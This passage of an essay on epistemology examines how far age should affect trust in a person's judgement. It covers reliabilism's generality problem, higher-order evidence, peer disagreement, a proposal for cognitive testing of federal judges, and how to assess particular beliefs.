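Very narrow descriptions of the process don't work either. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves look exactly like that, the process that leads from this exact sight to the belief "elm" is never wrong. The man would then be as justified as a botanist in believing that the tree is an elm, even though he relied on a superstition.

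Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution to the generality problem "worse than bleak". Olsson's *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011) treats a major part of the problem as an empirical question about how often people agree when they judge reliability. Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification. If so, giving up reliabilism would not get rid of it.

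The neighbour doesn't need a general solution, because he only wants to predict whether the nurse is right. He should use the description that includes the most facts relevant to her accuracy, as long as there are enough cases to estimate how often such judgements are right. "A nurse's recognition of a familiar illness" is much better than "intuition at 75". Adding that she retired ten years ago and has cataracts might make it better still, but nobody has measured how often such nurses are right, so he would have to guess how far to lower the 95%.

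### Age as indirect evidence

Age is evidence about accuracy only because it correlates with things that affect accuracy, such as fluid intelligence, knowledge and eyesight. A simple calculation shows how weak this evidence can be. Its numbers are illustrative, although the first is within the range researchers have found.

Suppose age correlates at -0.5 with fluid intelligence, fluid intelligence correlates at 0.3 with accuracy on some kind of question, and age affects accuracy in no other way. The correlation between age and accuracy is then:

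-0.5 × 0.3 = -0.15

Squaring this gives 0.0225, so age accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. If age and accuracy both follow a bell curve and you pick two people at random, the older one will be less accurate about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if age were unrelated to accuracy.

Knowledge adds a second path. If age correlates at 0.4 with knowledge, and each SD of knowledge improves accuracy by 0.4 SD, this path contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The two paths sum to 0.01, so age barely predicts accuracy, even though fluid intelligence declines with age and matters for accuracy.

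The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each year of age makes the same difference. In fact, fluid intelligence declines faster late in life, so age probably matters more among people over 75 than these figures suggest.
- The 0.3 and the 0.4 are separate effects. With both paths in the calculation, the 0.3 has to be the effect of fluid intelligence among people who know equally much, and the 0.4 the effect of knowledge among people with equal fluid intelligence.
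- Age has no other effect on accuracy, for example through hearing, motivation or what people learned at school.
- All the figures are for the same kind of question. On entirely new problems, fluid intelligence might have an effect of 0.6 and knowledge none, which would give -0.30, or 9% of the variation.

More direct evidence of a person's abilities can make their age uninformative, or even make greater age a reason to trust them more. If age affects accuracy only through fluid intelligence, and you know a person's exact fluid intelligence, their age adds nothing. If knowledge matters too, older people will tend to know more than younger people with the same fluid intelligence, so greater age becomes a reason to trust someone slightly more. Real tests measure fluid intelligence with some error, so age still helps a little in estimating it.

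A track record is usually better evidence than a test score because it directly measures the reliability you want to judge. Suppose birdwatchers aged 45 identify 80% of songs correctly on average, and those aged 75 identify 76%. You check 100 of a 75-year-old's answers and find that 90 are right. If you give the average for the person's age as much weight as 20 checked answers, your estimate of their accuracy should be (0.76 × 20 + 90) ÷ 120, or 87.7%. For a 45-year-old with the same record, it would be 88.3%. The record reduces the difference that age makes from four percentage points to less than one.

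The record has to be recent. If the 100 answers are from fifteen years ago, the birdwatcher's hearing may have got worse since, which is more likely between the ages of 60 and 75 than between 30 and 45.

When somebody gives an argument, you may not need to estimate their reliability. If the 80-year-old treasurer of a tennis club says that £200 is missing and hands you the receipts, you can add them up yourself, and the treasurer's age makes no difference to the sum. Age could still affect whether all the receipts are there, because you are relying on the treasurer's memory for that.

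### Should you trust yourself less as you get older?

People can't treat their own reasoning quite as they would a stranger's. Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which is about the world, from higher-order evidence, which is about how well someone is thinking. For example, black clouds outside the window are first-order evidence against the belief that it will be sunny (De Benedetto and Peruzzi, 2026). Learning that your reasoning has probably declined is higher-order evidence, because it is about your thinking rather than the subject you're thinking about. David Christensen, a philosopher who has written a good deal about higher-order evidence, described it to the online philosophy magazine 3:16 as "a weird, indirect sort of evidence".

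Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that evidence about the reliability of our own thinking should change what we believe. In one example, a doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, and then a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor should become less confident in the diagnosis until there is time to recheck it, even though the patient's symptoms haven't changed.

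In another example, a drug ruins people's logical reasoning without their noticing. It affects 80% of those who take it, and they almost always get simple puzzles wrong. You solve a puzzle, feel certain of the answer, and then learn that the drug was in your coffee. Christensen thinks you should lose most of your confidence, even if you are one of the unaffected 20% and your reasoning was perfect. You can't conclude that you are immune from how obvious your answer seems, because affected people find their own answers just as obvious. You have to set aside your reasons for the answer, at least partly, however good they are. A friend who solved the same puzzle without drinking the coffee has no such reason for doubt.

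If Christensen is right, older people should lower their confidence to allow for the likely decline in their reasoning, but by no more than the decline itself. The drug would leave you with roughly a 20% chance of being right. Suppose instead that people like you get 90% of some kind of financial calculation right at 50 and 86% at 75. If you are 75 and still 90% sure of each answer, you should be about four percentage points less sure.

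Even this adjustment may be too large, because someone whose confidence already reflects how often they have been right lately would be counting the decline twice. The adjustment also does not apply to a belief that a person worked out at 40 and has remembered since.

Some philosophers doubt that higher-order evidence can work as Christensen describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains the difficulty using the case of Aisha, a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then learns that she may be short of oxygen. Her evidence about the fuel still strongly supports her conclusion, and a lack of oxygen has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Yet it seems reckless for her to stay as confident as she was.

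Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that we can accommodate such cases only with a two-tier theory of justification, and that even then they lead to a further puzzle. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that one argument against higher-order evidence relies on an unjustifiable assumption.

In everyday life, people can often avoid having to decide how much to distrust their own reasoning by asking someone else to check it. Christensen suggests that it would be wrong for a drugged doctor to prescribe for a critically ill patient without asking a colleague to confirm the dose. Similarly, a 76-year-old who has worked out that a lump sum is better than a monthly pension can ask an independent adviser to check the calculation before the form is due.

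People can also prepare for a decline. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses how far we should defer to our own future opinions. For example, Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year. His future uncertainty is no reason to doubt it now, because he will only have lost information. Bob expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive well. He should ignore that future opinion, because his judgement will be impaired.

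A woman of 65 can guard against both kinds of loss. If she writes down why she chose her investments, she will still have the reasons at 85. If she also arranges for her bank to call her son before any large transfer, she will have some protection in case her judgement gets worse without her noticing.

### When an older and a younger person disagree

Elga's main subject is disagreement. Suppose you and a friend watch a close horse race, and you have always thought you are both equally good at judging races. You saw horse A win and your friend saw horse B win. Elga argues that you should now think each of you is equally likely to be right, a position called the equal weight view.

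He argues that favouring yourself would have an absurd result. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% sure that you were right each time you disagreed. After enough races, you could be almost certain that you were the better judge, without ever learning which horses won.

Families can easily mistake disagreement for failing judgement. If a daughter concludes that her father's judgement is failing because he disagrees with her about money more often than he used to, she is assuming that she was right each time. He could use the same disagreements to conclude that hers is failing. They need independent evidence, such as how the investments they argued about turned out.

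The equal weight view allows you to trust some people's judgement more than others'. Elga thinks that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match the chance you would have given yourself before thinking the question through, taking the circumstances into account. If you know that your friend reasons badly in hot weather, and it is hot, you can favour your own answer. Age can count in the same way if it affects how often each person is right on the subject.

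A small difference in accuracy matters more when two people disagree. Suppose the father is right about 86% of yes-or-no questions on some subject, the daughter is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. He alone is right 8.6% of the time (0.86 × 0.10), and she alone is right 12.6% of the time (0.90 × 0.14), so he is right in 41% of their disagreements (8.6 ÷ 21.2). If the subject is something he did for a living, and he is right 95% of the time while she is still right 90% of the time, he is right in 68% of their disagreements.

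Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view ignores the evidence that two disagreeing people started with. Suppose two people who think of each other as equals study the same evidence for a claim. One is 80% sure of it and the other 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who judged the evidence correctly should have to move as far as the one who misjudged it.

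Kelly also describes two people who are 70% and 90% sure of something that their evidence makes only 30% likely. They split the difference and end up 80% sure, which is the reasonable opinion according to the equal weight view. Kelly therefore thinks that the original evidence should still count, along with the other person's disagreement.

Elga would say of the first case that the person who judged correctly can't tell that they did just by comparing the two opinions. That seems right, but the two can also check the evidence together. If the father and daughter disagree about whether a care home contract allows the fees to rise, they would do better to read the clause together than to work out which of them is generally more reliable.

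### Should federal judges have to take cognitive tests?

Public institutions can't get to know each person as a family can, so they may be tempted to judge people by age. Kaufman proposes testing US federal judges instead. A panel of experts from both political sides would develop eight tests, including fluid reasoning, working memory, reading comprehension and knowledge of the law. All judges would take the tests, whatever their age, with the same pass marks. This fits Kaufman's warning that a group's average doesn't settle how well any individual can think.

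The tests would compare judges with adults of all ages. Ordinary IQ tests compare people with others their own age, so an 88-year-old judge can have an average IQ and still reason far less well than the average 30-year-old.

If the panel couldn't agree on a pass mark, Kaufman would fail only judges who scored below 70 on at least two tests, perhaps three, with an allowance for measurement error. Normal ageing would rarely make a judge fail. A judge who scored 130 for reasoning at 45 and lost five points a decade would still score 110 at 85. Even a loss of 35 points, about the largest average loss in Kaufman's data for people over 75, would leave the judge at 95. Although the ordinary decline in reasoning motivates the proposal, it would mostly identify judges with dementia or another serious impairment.

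The order of the tests is another problem. Judges would take the test of legal expertise first, and those who passed would skip the other seven. But Kaufman also argues that tests of knowledge are not enough, because judges need intact fluid reasoning to apply what they know to complex problems. Legal knowledge is the ability most likely to survive a decline in reasoning, so the judges Kaufman is most worried about could pass the first test and never have their reasoning tested.

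It is also unclear how well such tests predict job performance. Kaufman reports that early studies found correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 between IQ and job performance, so IQ accounted for 4% to 9% of the variation. Later researchers raised the correlation to about 0.50, or 25% of the variation, by correcting for measurement error and other distortions. Kaufman considers some of these corrections unjustified, notes that supervisors' ratings are a notoriously unreliable measure of performance, and concludes that the research offers "only mild support" for using cognitive tests in this way. The panel would therefore have to show that its tests predict judges' performance before anyone used them.

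The Association for Psychological Science's *lifetime of learning* reports no indication that job performance worsens with age. This is weaker evidence against testing federal judges, who can stay for life, than against testing workers who tend to leave a job when they can no longer do it.

Testing everyone also produces false alarms. The lower federal courts have around 800 judges. Suppose 40 of them are seriously impaired, and the tests identify 32 of these but also wrongly fail 5% of the other 760, which is 38 judges. More than half of the 70 judges who failed would be able to do their jobs. Kaufman allows for this with appeals and a full individual examination by a neuropsychologist. The proposal would be hard to defend without them.

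Kaufman argues that the plan doesn't discriminate against older people because it applies to everyone. Older judges would still fail more often, but because of their scores rather than their age, whereas a compulsory retirement age would remove capable and impaired judges alike. Kaufman would also remove test questions biased by ethnicity, gender or social background, and give an automatic appeal to judges who needed accommodation.

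A law to remove judges based on test results might also be unconstitutional. Brian Hays, a lawyer whom Kaufman consulted, suggests that the chief judge of a lower court could stop giving cases to an impaired colleague, who would keep the title and salary. This wouldn't work for the Supreme Court. It would also let chief judges sideline colleagues they disagree with, so the panel's independence would matter as much as the quality of its tests.

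### What to ask about a particular belief

For a single belief, four questions are usually more useful than the person's age. When did they form it? How familiar is the subject to them? What feedback have they had? Have they revised it since? Here are some possible answers for three beliefs of a retired electrician aged 78:

| | Old rubber-covered wiring is a fire risk | Butter is good for burns | A new investment fund is safe |
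|---|---|---|---|
| **When formed** | At 25, at work | As a child | Last month |
| **Familiarity** | Very familiar | Slightly familiar | Unfamiliar |
| **Feedback** | Saw the damage for 40 years | Little, as small burns heal anyway | None yet |
| **Revision** | Kept up to date by training courses | Never | Not yet |

His belief about wiring is the most trustworthy of the three because it comes from regular work with clear feedback, which makes an expert's intuition reliable. His belief about butter is wrong, but he learned it from adults in the 1950s. Only his belief about the fund depends on how well he reasons now, so his age matters most for that belief, and it is the one he should ask somebody to check.

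Goldman's theory helps explain why the first question matters. Memory can't be expected to produce true beliefs if the original beliefs were false, so Goldman requires only that it usually produce true beliefs when the original ones were true. A belief that was justified at 25 can therefore stay justified at 78, even if the person has forgotten the evidence for it.

So asking the electrician to defend his beliefs would be a poor way to find out which to trust. He may no longer remember why rubber-covered wiring is dangerous, but he could probably give several reasons for trusting the fund, because the salesman gave them to him last month.
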